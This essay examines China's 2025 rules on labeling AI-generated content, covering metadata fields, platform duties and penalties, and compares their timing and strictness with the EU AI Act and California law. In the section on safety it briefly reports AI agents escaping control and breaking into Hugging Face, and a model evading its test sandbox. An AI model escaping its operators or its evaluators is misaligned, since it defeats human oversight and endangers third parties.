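# Do China's 2025 AI content labeling rules show faster safety regulation than the West's?

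## What China's labeling rules require

China's labeling rules require companies to label the text, images, audio and video that their artificial intelligence (AI) services produce. An explicit label is one people can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a video. An implicit label records that a file came from an AI service and is stored in the file's metadata, data that software reads but viewers do not see. The main document is the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Measures), which four Chinese agencies published in March 2025 and which took effect on 1 September 2025.

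Commentators often cite the Measures as proof that China regulates AI safety faster than the West. Whether they are right depends on who acted first on labeling, how well labeling represents safety regulation in general, and whether the rules work in practice. It also depends on what the rules require, which popular summaries often get wrong.

### Who issued the Measures, and their legal rank

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, is the lead agency for the Measures. It issued them with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecommunications; the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police; and the National Radio and Television Administration, which regulates broadcasting. Their joint notice, which one English translation titles *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (CAC,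 2025), is dated 7 March 2025. The CAC put it online a week later.

China's legislature did not vote on the Measures, which rank low even among agency rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) called them a "normative document" (规范性文件), the tier below departmental rules, in a question-and-answer sheet reproduced in Chinese and English in Geopolitechs' newsletter post *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. Chinese ministries issue their weightier rules as numbered orders signed by the ministers. The CAC's earlier labeling rules, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), were issued as Order No. 12, and China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) classes them as a "departmental rule". The Measures were issued as a notice to provincial offices.

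Companies still have to comply. The Measures spell out duties that already existed in higher-ranking rules, and they came with a mandatory technical standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), GB 45438-2025 (the national standard). Chinese standards with the prefix "GB" are compulsory, unlike "GB/T" standards, which are recommendations. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which translates the whole text, describes the authority of such standards as close to that of law and adds that compliance staff may find them more useful than the law itself.

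### The duties before 2025

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019), provisions on online audio and video in force from 1 January 2020, introduced the first labeling duty. Article 11 required services and users who made or spread "non-authentic" audio or video with deep learning or virtual reality to label it conspicuously. Article 12 required a service that found an unlabeled item to stop transmitting it until it was labeled. The provisions did not specify the label's size, position or wording.

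The algorithm provisions of 2021, in force from March 2022, extended the labeling duty beyond audio and video. Article 9 requires a service that discovers unmarked synthetic information to mark it before letting it spread further, according to the translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, described these provisions as the first to require labeling at the distribution stage, in a February 2026 article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. However, the 2019 provisions had already required this for audio and video.

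The two kinds of label date from the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), issued in November 2022 and in force from 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for generating or altering content with deep learning and similar techniques. In the English text from AGORA, a database of AI laws, Article 16 requires providers to attach technical marks that do not get in the user's way. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where a service might confuse or mislead the public. Article 18 forbids anyone to delete, alter or conceal either mark by technical means. In August 2023, new rules extended these duties to generative AI services, and a standards committee published a first guide to tagging their output, according to Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI Generated Content* (2023).

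So the principle was already old by 2025, and the Measures mostly added detail. They list what the metadata must contain and where the explicit label goes in each format. App stores, which already had to check AI apps' security assessments and filings, must now check labeling materials too. The Measures also set out a procedure for platforms to sort uploads, extend the ban on removing labels to anyone who supplies tools for removing them, and give users a lawful way to obtain output with no explicit label. The national standard added numerical requirements. It is the first mandatory national standard on AI, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a mid-2026 analysis by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL).

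### One video, from prompt to feed

When a Chinese service generates a video with AI, the company that runs the service, called the generation provider, must put an explicit label in the video. The label must contain "AI" or the Chinese for "artificial intelligence", plus the Chinese for "generated" or "synthesized". The height of the characters must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side, which is 54 pixels for a 1080-by-1920 phone video. The label must appear at an edge or corner of the opening frame and stay for at least two seconds at normal speed.

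The provider may repeat the label in the middle or at the end of the clip, but the standard does not require it. A viewer who starts at the third second, or sees only a later excerpt, may find no label in the picture.

The standard's requirements for each format are as follows.

| Content | Form of explicit label | Position | Size or timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small raised "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Legible font and color |
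| Image | Words | Edge or corner | At least 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken notice or rhythm | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Speech at normal speed, about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame | At least 5% of the shortest side, for at least 2 seconds |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame | At least 5% of the shortest side |
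| Chat window or other interface | Words | Beside the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | On display continuously |

The audio rhythm is short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI." Yu explained that the cue is for recordings that are too short for a spoken notice or otherwise unsuited to one.

The provider must also write an implicit label into the clip's metadata, in a field whose name includes "AIGC" (AI-generated content). The field holds seven values, some of which change when the clip reaches a distribution platform, meaning a social network or other service where users publish.

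| Metadata value | When the provider creates the clip | After a platform publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1, for AI-generated | 1 |
| ContentProducer | Provider's name or code | The same |
| ProduceID | Provider's unique number for the clip | The same |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data, such as a digital signature | The same |
| ContentPropagator | Same as ContentProducer | Platform's name or code |
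| PropagateID | Same as ProduceID | Platform's unique number for the clip |
| ReservedCode2 | Space for the platform | Optional security data from the platform |

A digital watermark, which hides a signal in the picture or sound itself, is optional. The CAC cited cost and technical difficulty, and for the same reasons it does not require hidden marks in the wording of text. Metadata is stored in a file, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph from a chat window into a message.

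The app store's role comes earlier, when the video service first applies for a listing. Article 7 requires the store to ask whether the app generates content with AI and, if it does, to check the developer's labeling materials. This review covers only the app, so the store never sees the flooded subway video.

Our user then uploads the clip to a social network. Article 10 requires the user to declare it as AI-made and to mark it with the platform's labeling function. The platform, for its part, must supply that function and remind users to declare. It then sorts the clip under Article 6:

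- If the metadata identifies the clip as AI-generated, the platform places a notice beside it stating that it is.
- If the metadata has no such entry but the user has declared the clip, the notice states that it *may be* AI-generated.
- If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of generation, the notice states that the clip is *suspected* to be AI-generated.

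In each case, the platform writes its own name and reference number into the metadata, along with the clip's status, which the standard codes as 1, 2 or 3 in the order above. Metadata therefore carries more weight than a user's declaration, which on its own leads only to a "may be" label, even when it is honest. The Measures also contain no procedure for people whose own footage a platform wrongly marks as suspected. A Chinese law article, *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, counts the lack of remedies among the Measures' flaws.

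If the clip spreads to a second and third platform, the metadata only has to identify the most recent one. Yu explained that recording every platform would burden platforms with extra storage and processing. An investigator who opens the file can therefore see who generated the clip and where it last appeared, but not which platforms it passed through in between.

### When a visible label is mandatory

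China's rules do not require a visible mark on all AI content, though many summaries say they do. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Content Rules* (2026), a compliance guide, says "every piece" must carry both a visible label and metadata. Huanqiu's *法治在线丨9月1日起 这些AI内容必须打标识*, a Chinese news report, says all AI-generated content must carry a label, which is true only if "label" includes metadata that readers cannot see. Translation may have contributed to the error. The English version of the CAC's question-and-answer sheet at Geopolitechs says providers must add explicit labels to "all" generated content, but the Chinese sentence has no word for "all".

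Article 4 of the Measures is narrower, requiring an explicit label only from services that fall under the first paragraph of Article 17 of the 2022 provisions, which covers services that might confuse or mislead the public. That paragraph lists chatbots and writing tools that simulate a person, voice synthesis, face generation and face swapping, and realistic immersive scenes. It ends with a catch-all for other services that "generate or significantly alter information content". An advisory appendix to the national standard adds text-to-image, music and text-to-video services, again where they might confuse the public.

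This condition is broad, and no official text defines confusion. A tool that repairs scratches in old photographs may fall outside it. The 2022 provisions include image restoration among deep synthesis techniques, but a repaired photograph need not mislead anyone about what it shows. The tool's provider would still have to write the metadata, because Article 5 of the Measures contains no confusion test. It would not have to add an explicit label, but the 2022 provisions would require it to offer users a labeling function and tell them about it.

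The exception also shrinks once content reaches a platform. Article 6 has no confusion test either, so a platform that finds AI metadata in an upload must put a visible notice beside it, however harmless the picture. The rules therefore come fairly close to requiring visible marks on all AI content on Chinese social networks, although they don't require generation providers to visibly mark everything their systems produce.

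Article 9 also lets a generation provider supply content without an explicit label if a user asks for it, on two conditions. The user agreement must set out the user's labeling duties and responsibility for how the content is used, and the provider must keep logs, including who received the content, for at least six months. The waiver does not cover the metadata label. Qian's example is an artist who is happy to disclose the use of AI but does not want a large watermark across the work. Such a user can edit and keep the unwatermarked file, but according to the CAC's answer sheet, anyone who publishes it must first declare it and add the label.

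### Whether platforms must detect AI content

Sources disagree about whether platforms must detect AI-generated content. OCPL holds that platforms "must actively detect" it. Inside Privacy, the blog of the law firm Covington, also reads the rules as requiring platforms to set up detection mechanisms. But Yu wrote, in the Geopolitechs translation, that the system does not require platforms to detect AI content, given what they can technically manage, and relies on users' declarations and any traces platforms identify.

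The wording of Article 6 supports Yu. It requires platforms to check the metadata of whatever users upload, but it mentions detection only as a condition. In AGORA's English text of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), the third item requires platforms to add a notice where they "detect explicit labels or other traces of generation and synthesis". The Chinese has the same structure (检测到……的, "in cases where it detects"). No clause requires platforms to look for traces, and neither the Measures nor the national standard sets an accuracy level for detection.

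The sensible reading of Article 6 is that platforms must read metadata and act on what they find. A platform with a poor detector therefore finds less and owes fewer notices, without breaching the article. OCPL's reading could be defended on the grounds that Article 6 opens by ordering platforms to adopt all the listed measures, including detection. But the second item, "where the user declares", has the same form as the detection item, and nobody reads it as a duty on platforms to make users declare.

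Neither side mentions that Article 12 of the 2019 provisions requires audio and video services to deploy technology for identifying non-authentic material. Those provisions remain in force, as OCPL notes, for audio and video situations that the Measures do not fully cover. A short-video platform therefore probably must run some kind of detection under a rule almost six years older than the Measures, though the rule sets no threshold for how well the detection must work. Yu's statement is accurate about the labeling system he was describing but too broad as an account of Chinese law on video.

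In August 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued six practice guides to accompany the Measures, including a framework for detecting synthetic content, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025). Qian describes the detection guidance as non-binding and vague.

### Penalties

The Measures contain no fines or other penalties of their own, because they are a normative document and China's Administrative Penalty Law does not let such documents create penalties. Article 13 leaves violations to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities to handle under other laws and rules.

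The 2019 and 2022 provisions also refer to other laws instead of naming a fine, though the 2022 provisions add that serious consequences call for heavier punishment. The 2021 algorithm provisions do set penalties, including a fine, for cases where no higher law does. If a service discovers synthetic content and still lets it circulate unmarked, the authorities first warn it and order it to correct the fault. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, or about $1,400 to $14,000.

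## The case that China moved faster than the West

### Who makes the claim

Most people who put China ahead on labeling say that it was first. When the Measures took effect, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese social media firms comply with strict AI labelling law* called China "the first major country" to legislate for AI content labels and said Western countries might soon do something similar. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, also called China the first major nation to do so in SiliconANGLE's *China's top social media platforms take steps to comply* (2025), though he wondered whether the tags were meant for users or the government. Xinhua, the state news agency, described the rules as "a regulatory first in this field" in *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). The CAC's Yu Yonghe was less direct, saying that foreign media had recognized the system's "leading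 and demonstrative role internationally", in the translation at Geopolitechs.

Lawyers tend to claim instead that China's rules are stricter. In *Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the French lawyer Fauchoux (2025) wrote that China "goes further" than Europe and that the EU AI Act already looked "partly outdated". In *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China*, Bond and Ren (2025) judged the EU's labeling provisions "less comprehensive and well developed than the Measures", but expected EU guidelines and a code of practice to close part of the gap.

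None of these writers says that China regulates AI safety in general faster than the West. Tom's Hardware and Fauchoux come closest, but they are writing about labels. Being faster also differs from being first or stricter, because a government that starts early can be first even if it works slowly.

### What the dates show

China released its draft labeling rules in September 2024 and the final text in March 2025, with "very little" changed, according to Trivium China's *CAC finalizes AI labeling rules* (2025). The rules took effect in September 2025.

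The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The law is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended it. Its labeling rules, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026. AI systems already on the market by then had four more months to comply with Article 50(2), which requires machine-readable marks on AI output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. That grace period ended on 2 December 2026, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The duty to disclose deepfakes had no grace period.

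In the United States, California moved first. Legislators introduced SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, in January 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) enters into force*, and the governor signed it on 19 September 2024. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, only four months after China's Measures. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports that a second law, AB 853, delayed that date to 2 August 2026. According to LexBlog, the reason for the delay was to align with the EU.

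The table compares the three, with durations rounded to whole months. It leaves out narrower US state laws, such as those on deepfakes in election campaigns.

| Clock | China | EU | California | China compared with the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labeling duty in effect | 1 January 2020 (audio and video only) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 79 months earlier |
| First duty on AI services to embed hidden marks | 10 January 2023 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 43 months earlier |
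| Current rules in effect | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 11 months earlier |
| First draft to effect | 12 months | 63 months | 30 months | 51 months shorter |
| Final text to effect | 6 months | 26 months | 22 months | 20 months shorter |
| Adoption of the current rules | 7 March 2025 | 13 June 2024 | 19 September 2024 | 9 months later |

China is ahead on every measure of timing except the last. Its lead over the EU under current rules is 11 months, or 15 months for AI systems that were already on the EU market, which include most of the well-known ones.

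The last row still matters because it shows that Europe and California did not copy the Measures. The EU adopted Article 50 before China published a draft. The Western laws did influence each other. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the three academics who chaired the EU's working group on marking say California's law played an "instrumental role" in shaping the European rules.

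The comparison with the widest gap, 12 months against 63, is also the least fair. The AI Act is a long statute that bans some uses of AI and regulates high-risk systems, and only one of its articles covers labeling. The Measures deal only with labeling and add detail to duties already in Chinese law. Their closest EU counterpart is the code of practice, which sets out how companies should mark content. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) dates the code's two drafts to December 2025 and March 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) dates the final version to 10 June. The duties applied about eight months after the first draft, which is faster than China's twelve.

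The code is voluntary, however, while China's national standard is compulsory. Chinese companies also had longer to prepare. The rules and the standard came out together, almost six months before they took effect, and Trivium says regulators rarely manage to release both at once. European companies did not get the official interpretation of Article 50 until 20 July 2026, when the European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), 13 days before the duties applied.

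### Whether the early start helps China's case

Most of the press coverage treated the Measures as a new idea, though Trivium counted them as China's fourth AI regulation.

The earlier labeling duties can be used to argue that China was no faster. If the count starts with the audio and video rules that took effect in January 2020, China took 68 months to get from its first labeling duty to a rule on label size. The EU took 63 months to get from a proposal to a law in application.

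Chinese services had a legal duty to label throughout those 68 months and European ones did not, so China's lead is much longer than the 11 months that the news stories imply. That longer lead shows that China regulated first, but weakens the case that it moved faster. A government that starts six years early and then adds detail in stages has shown foresight, or at least an early interest in the subject, without showing that it can act quickly.

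The deep synthesis provisions of January 2023 are a better starting point for measuring China's lead than the 2019 provisions, which were so loose that it was hard to tell whether a service had complied. The 2023 provisions also covered text and images, and they required hidden technical marks, the same kind of duty that Article 50(2) imposes. Measured from January 2023, China was 43 months ahead of both the EU and California.

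### Whose rules are stricter

If someone makes a fake video of a flooded subway with an AI service and posts it for fun, the service, the person and the platform all have labeling duties in China. In the EU, only the AI service has a firm duty, to embed a machine-readable mark. Article 50 also requires "deployers", meaning people and organizations that use AI systems, to disclose deepfakes visibly, but the Commission excludes anyone who acts in a purely personal capacity, and gives the example of a person who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) points out that this exemption could cover a large share of social media users.

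Article 50 puts no labeling duty on platforms or app stores either, as Bond and Ren note. The relevant EU law for platforms is the Digital Services Act of October 2022, which obliges those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on deepfakes, along with an easy tool for users to flag them, as one way to do this, but a platform may choose other measures. Rijsbosch and colleagues conclude that labeling is "not a direct legal obligation" but that later guidance makes it a clear expectation. Sekwenz (2026) adds in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* that neither law settles how much AI editing a video can contain before someone has to label it.

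The EU also requires visible labels on less content than China does. Its "deepfake" category is narrower than China's category of content that might confuse the public, and it excludes text. AI-written text needs a visible label only if it informs the public on a matter of public interest and nobody has reviewed it or taken editorial control. Satirical and artistic deepfakes must be disclosed, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

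Fauchoux is right that China goes further on visible labels, but he overstates the point by writing that the Chinese rules have no exceptions. He overlooks the confusion test and the Article 9 waiver.

The EU asks for more than China on hidden marks, since China requires only metadata. Article 50(2) requires marks that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible. According to Sekwenz, the March 2026 draft of the code generally called for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. This matters in practice because anyone can strip metadata by taking a screenshot, while a good watermark may survive.

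California's law does less than China's Measures in some respects and more in others. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) sets out the duties as they stood on 2 August 2026. AI services must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and must give users the option of a visible one. Text is exempt. Each service must also provide a free public tool that shows whether its system made a given file, and a company that licenses its model to others must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the hidden disclosure. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must let buyers embed provenance data, or information about where a recording came from. The Measures do not require a public detection tool and have no rule for cameras.

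From 1 January 2027, platforms in California must check uploads for provenance data and show users what they find. The rule applies to platforms with more than two million monthly users, according to the National Law Review. That threshold is much lower than the EU's, and unlike the EU's provision, the California rule imposes a direct duty.

California has since tightened the law. SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect, ended an exemption for AI systems with up to a million monthly users, as described in Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The governor's announcement that day, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), lists a new ban on deleting digital watermarks, comparable to one China has had since January 2023.

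The US federal government has no labeling mandate. In August 2026, Morgan Lewis described federal efforts as still "in early stages". At the end of September, AI executives met President Trump in Washington and endorsed industry self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). If "the West" means the US federal government, China's lead is still growing. But California's law covers any generative AI system publicly available in the state, so the large American developers have to comply with it.

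Comparing only China and the West also leaves out other countries. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which includes a labeling duty, took effect in January 2026, and India's amended rules for online platforms followed in February. Both took effect after China's Measures and before Article 50. Spain had a bill in March 2025 that proposed fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, but it still needed parliamentary approval when IPTC (2025), a standards body for the news media, described it.

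### Why agencies move faster than legislatures

The Measures needed the agreement of four agencies of the same government, and no vote. An EU law needs a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. Even small changes go through this process, including the four-month grace period in a 2026 law that amended the AI Act. Before that law could pass, the European Central Bank and two advisory committees gave opinions. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council agreed on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the deadline it changed.

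India also used executive rules, and it went from published draft to effect in about four months, a third of the time China took. But the CAC had a particular reason to act. Trivium reports that Chinese regulators worry about AI content that breaks censorship rules, and that they therefore tied labeling to the country's wider system for tracing content.

Part of the Western delay was also deliberate. The EU's legislators gave companies two years' notice of Article 50, and California postponed a law that was ready to take effect. A long lead time makes a government look slow by any of these measures, but it gives companies time to build the systems they need to comply.

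The legislative route is slower, but it produces law that can create its own penalties, which a Chinese normative document cannot do. It also lets outsiders see who changed what. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* records that the Commission first proposed a six-month grace period, to 2 February 2027. The final law allowed four months. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) publicly records that the Assembly passed AB 853 by 58 votes to 2 and that two senators opposed it in committee.

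The same document shows how this openness can weaken a law. Senate amendments of 5 September 2025 delayed the existing law, added exemptions and removed several planned duties on platforms and device makers. China's platforms also had a say, but earlier and less visibly. Yu writes that leading platforms took part in pilot tests, and that the drafters chose metadata over compulsory watermarks after "extensive multi-stakeholder consultations". He does not say which companies asked for that choice.

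## The case that labeling rules say little about safety regulation

Someone who sees "AI-generated" in the corner of a video has a reason to doubt it, which gives some protection against deception and fraud. But AI safety usually also covers dangers unrelated to whether content looks real. A model may have dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. It may escape its operators' control, or thieves may copy it and remove its safeguards. A country could label every synthetic image it produces and still have no rules on any of these dangers.

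Content labels would not have prevented two incidents from the summer of 2026, both mentioned in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the closed environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

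Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, and officials apply it to anything from software flaws to social stability. A Chinese "security assessment" of an AI model can therefore consist largely of checking the model's political answers.

Deception is still a safety problem. The EU's voluntary code for advanced models lists harmful manipulation, along with loss of control, among the risks that companies should assess. Labeling is therefore a small part of safety regulation, and a government that adopts labeling rules early can still be late to regulate other risks.

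### What the labels are for

Chinese officials present the Measures as a response to the misuse of AI content, not as a control on dangerous models. In an article translated by Geopolitechs, the CAC's Yu Yonghe says that labeling is a response to disinformation, deepfake fraud and malicious outputs, and that labels should let people establish which content is synthetic, who generated it and where. His broader aims are a "clean and upright" cyberspace, protection of internet users' rights, and national security.

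Yu also reports that labels help to settle who owns a work, spot forged evidence in court and stop people from abusing refunds in online shopping, presumably with fake photos of damaged goods. He comes closest to a claim about AI safety in general when he calls labeling a foundation for governing AI over its "full life-cycle", but he never mentions dangerous capabilities or loss of human control.

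### The state-control criticism

Critics see a political purpose in China's AI rules. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang wrote in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that Beijing regulates AI so actively mainly because it fears losing control over public discourse. One of her examples is the news app Toutiao, which temporarily disappeared from Chinese app stores in 2018 for circulating inappropriate content. Its owner, ByteDance, blamed the recommendation algorithm, and the authorities told the company to align its content with socialist values. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objects that Beijing can veto both AI products and their output.

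Labels can help with this kind of control because the metadata identifies the provider and gives each clip a unique number. The metadata does not have to include the user's name, but a provider that keeps logs could match the number to an account. Police could then trace a satirical clip about an official the same way they would trace a fake video of a flood.

Fraud and impersonation, however, harm people under any government. Yu himself lists the infringement of citizens' rights among the harms that labels address. The EU and California, which have no comparable censorship, have also imposed labeling requirements. Even Zhang warns that China's large underground economy, which already produces counterfeit goods and fake reviews, could use AI for fraud.

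This reply defends labeling well, though it doesn't remove the worry about who else can use the records. But the dispute is about motives, and the objection to treating labels as proof of a safety lead doesn't depend on them. The Measures contain nothing about biological weapons, whether or not the CAC wrote them purely to protect pensioners from scams.

### Western rules on advanced models

The requirements each government places on companies that build the most advanced models are a better test of who regulates AI safety faster. The table shows these requirements as of early December 2026.

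| Instrument | Binding? | In force? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes | Since August 2025 | Documentation and copyright, plus severe risks for the most powerful models |
| EU high-risk rules | Yes, once they apply | No, postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring and medical devices |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Since January 2026 | Catastrophic risks |
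| US executive order on advanced models | Officially voluntary | Since June 2026 | Government access before release |
| China's filing and security assessment | Yes | Since August 2023 for generative AI | Mostly content |
| China's AI safety frameworks | No | Published in 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Many risks, including loss of control |
| China's guidelines on AI agents | Guidance | Since May 2026 | Agents that misbehave |
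| China's comprehensive AI law | Not enacted | No | Not yet settled |

Of these rules, the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are the broadest that already bind companies. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes two levels of duties. Every provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it and comply with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones, must also run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

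The EU has been slower with its high-risk rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that a July 2026 law moved the deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, so the delays are 16 and 12 months. They count against Europe's speed and affect protections for people who apply for a job or a loan, but they do not affect the duties for general-purpose models.

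California's SB 53 is narrower. It requires large developers of advanced models to publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Mills gives the maximum penalty as $1 million, a small sum for a company of that size. Developers write their own plans, and no official has to approve a model before its release. Still, the law took effect about three months after the governor signed it in September 2025, half the time that China allowed between the final text of the Measures and their start date.

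The US federal government has no comprehensive AI statute, but in June 2026 it intervened in model releases more directly than the EU or California had. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal-affairs site, argues that the president could not lawfully have required licensing without a statute authorizing it.

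Ten days later, the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the episode "chaotic". The administration revoked public access to the model because of security fears, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not want this to become "the long-term default".

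The Foundation for American Innovation calls the result a de facto licensing system that companies cannot refuse. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it arbitrary and suggests that the administration's long feud with Anthropic may have played a part. The administration reportedly finalized its framework for advanced models in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

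The events of June 2026 are good evidence that the US government can stop a release within days, but they do little to show that it has a system for deciding when to do so. A company can't comply with criteria it hasn't seen, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

### Chinese rules on advanced models

Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services that can influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the CAC before they launch. Zhang described China as the first and only country to require a license for such services. On paper, these requirements are stricter than the EU's duties or SB 53, neither of which makes companies wait for approval.

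The checkpoint is poorly suited to catching dangerous models. Zhang found that the assessments "predominantly focus on information control" and neglect other aspects of safety. The rules also cover only services offered to the public, which leaves out research, internal use and products for businesses. A company could therefore train a model with dangerous capabilities and use it internally without filing anything under these rules. By January 2024, Chinese companies had introduced 238 large language models, and only about 40 had approval. The requirement had also loosened by then. Lawyers told Zhang that many companies now only had to register their assessments with a local CAC office.

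Chinese officials do take loss of control seriously. The Straits Times reports that a framework issued under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 said future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added "preventing loss of control" as a principle. A third version followed in September 2026 and, according to Mills, extends to AI agents and open-source models. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing's framework also warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

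These frameworks are guidance. Under the May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, which are more specific, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and users should keep the final decision. In July the authorities also began to build a safety benchmark for large models, though *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) gives data leaks and hallucinations (false statements by a model) as examples of the risks it addresses.

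The language has since grown stronger. In November 2026 an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) cautions that some readers may take this as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the article does not call for slowing down.

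China has not passed the comprehensive AI law that could turn some of this into binding duties. In March 2026 the justice minister promised to speed up research into AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that by 3 November an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, was promising to speed up the legislation itself and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. That is progress, but the report gives no date for a draft.

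### Is Chinese regulation lenient?

Zhang mainly argues that China's AI rules look strict but are lenient in practice, and that they exist partly to promote the industry. The state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to hold them back. She points to the 2023 generative AI rules, whose draft required providers to ensure that output was true and accurate, and gave them three months to retrain a model that produced illegal content. The final version required only appropriate measures and dropped the deadline. When she wrote, the authorities had not used any of the new AI laws to hold a company liable for AI-related infringements. She expected this leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over Western ones, but also to raise the risk of accidents.

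Much of what followed supports her. She wrote that a national AI law could be years away, and nearly three years later China still does not have one. TMTPost's news brief *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reports that when an NDRC spokesman set out the agency's AI plans in July 2026, he put innovation first, applications second and the promise of a faster AI law last. The Measures also do not require watermarks, which spares companies the cost of adding them.

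Other evidence counts at least partly against Zhang. The CAC now has a compulsory labeling standard and has sanctioned apps for breaking the labeling rules, so companies' duties no longer exist only on paper. However, Zhang also described Chinese policy as actively controlling content while regulating lightly elsewhere, and tougher labeling fits that description well. A binding duty to test models for dangerous capabilities would be evidence of real strictness, but so far Chinese standards only allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, according to The Straits Times. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, evaded a test environment run by a British institute.

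Her comparison with the West is the most outdated part of her argument. She expected the EU to burden its companies with strict rules and enforce them rigorously, but the EU then postponed a large part of those rules. She saw few enforcement actions against AI companies in the United States, but two years later the US government revoked public access to one company's latest model. Leniency toward industry no longer reliably distinguishes China from its rivals, and perhaps it never did.

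### Which claim survives

China was faster on labels and on content rules more broadly. In 2023 it had a pre-release check on chatbots that neither the EU nor the United States has copied. But "faster" does not quite fit these content rules, because most Western governments are not trying to adopt similar ones. American courts would probably strike down a law that made chatbots uphold official values.

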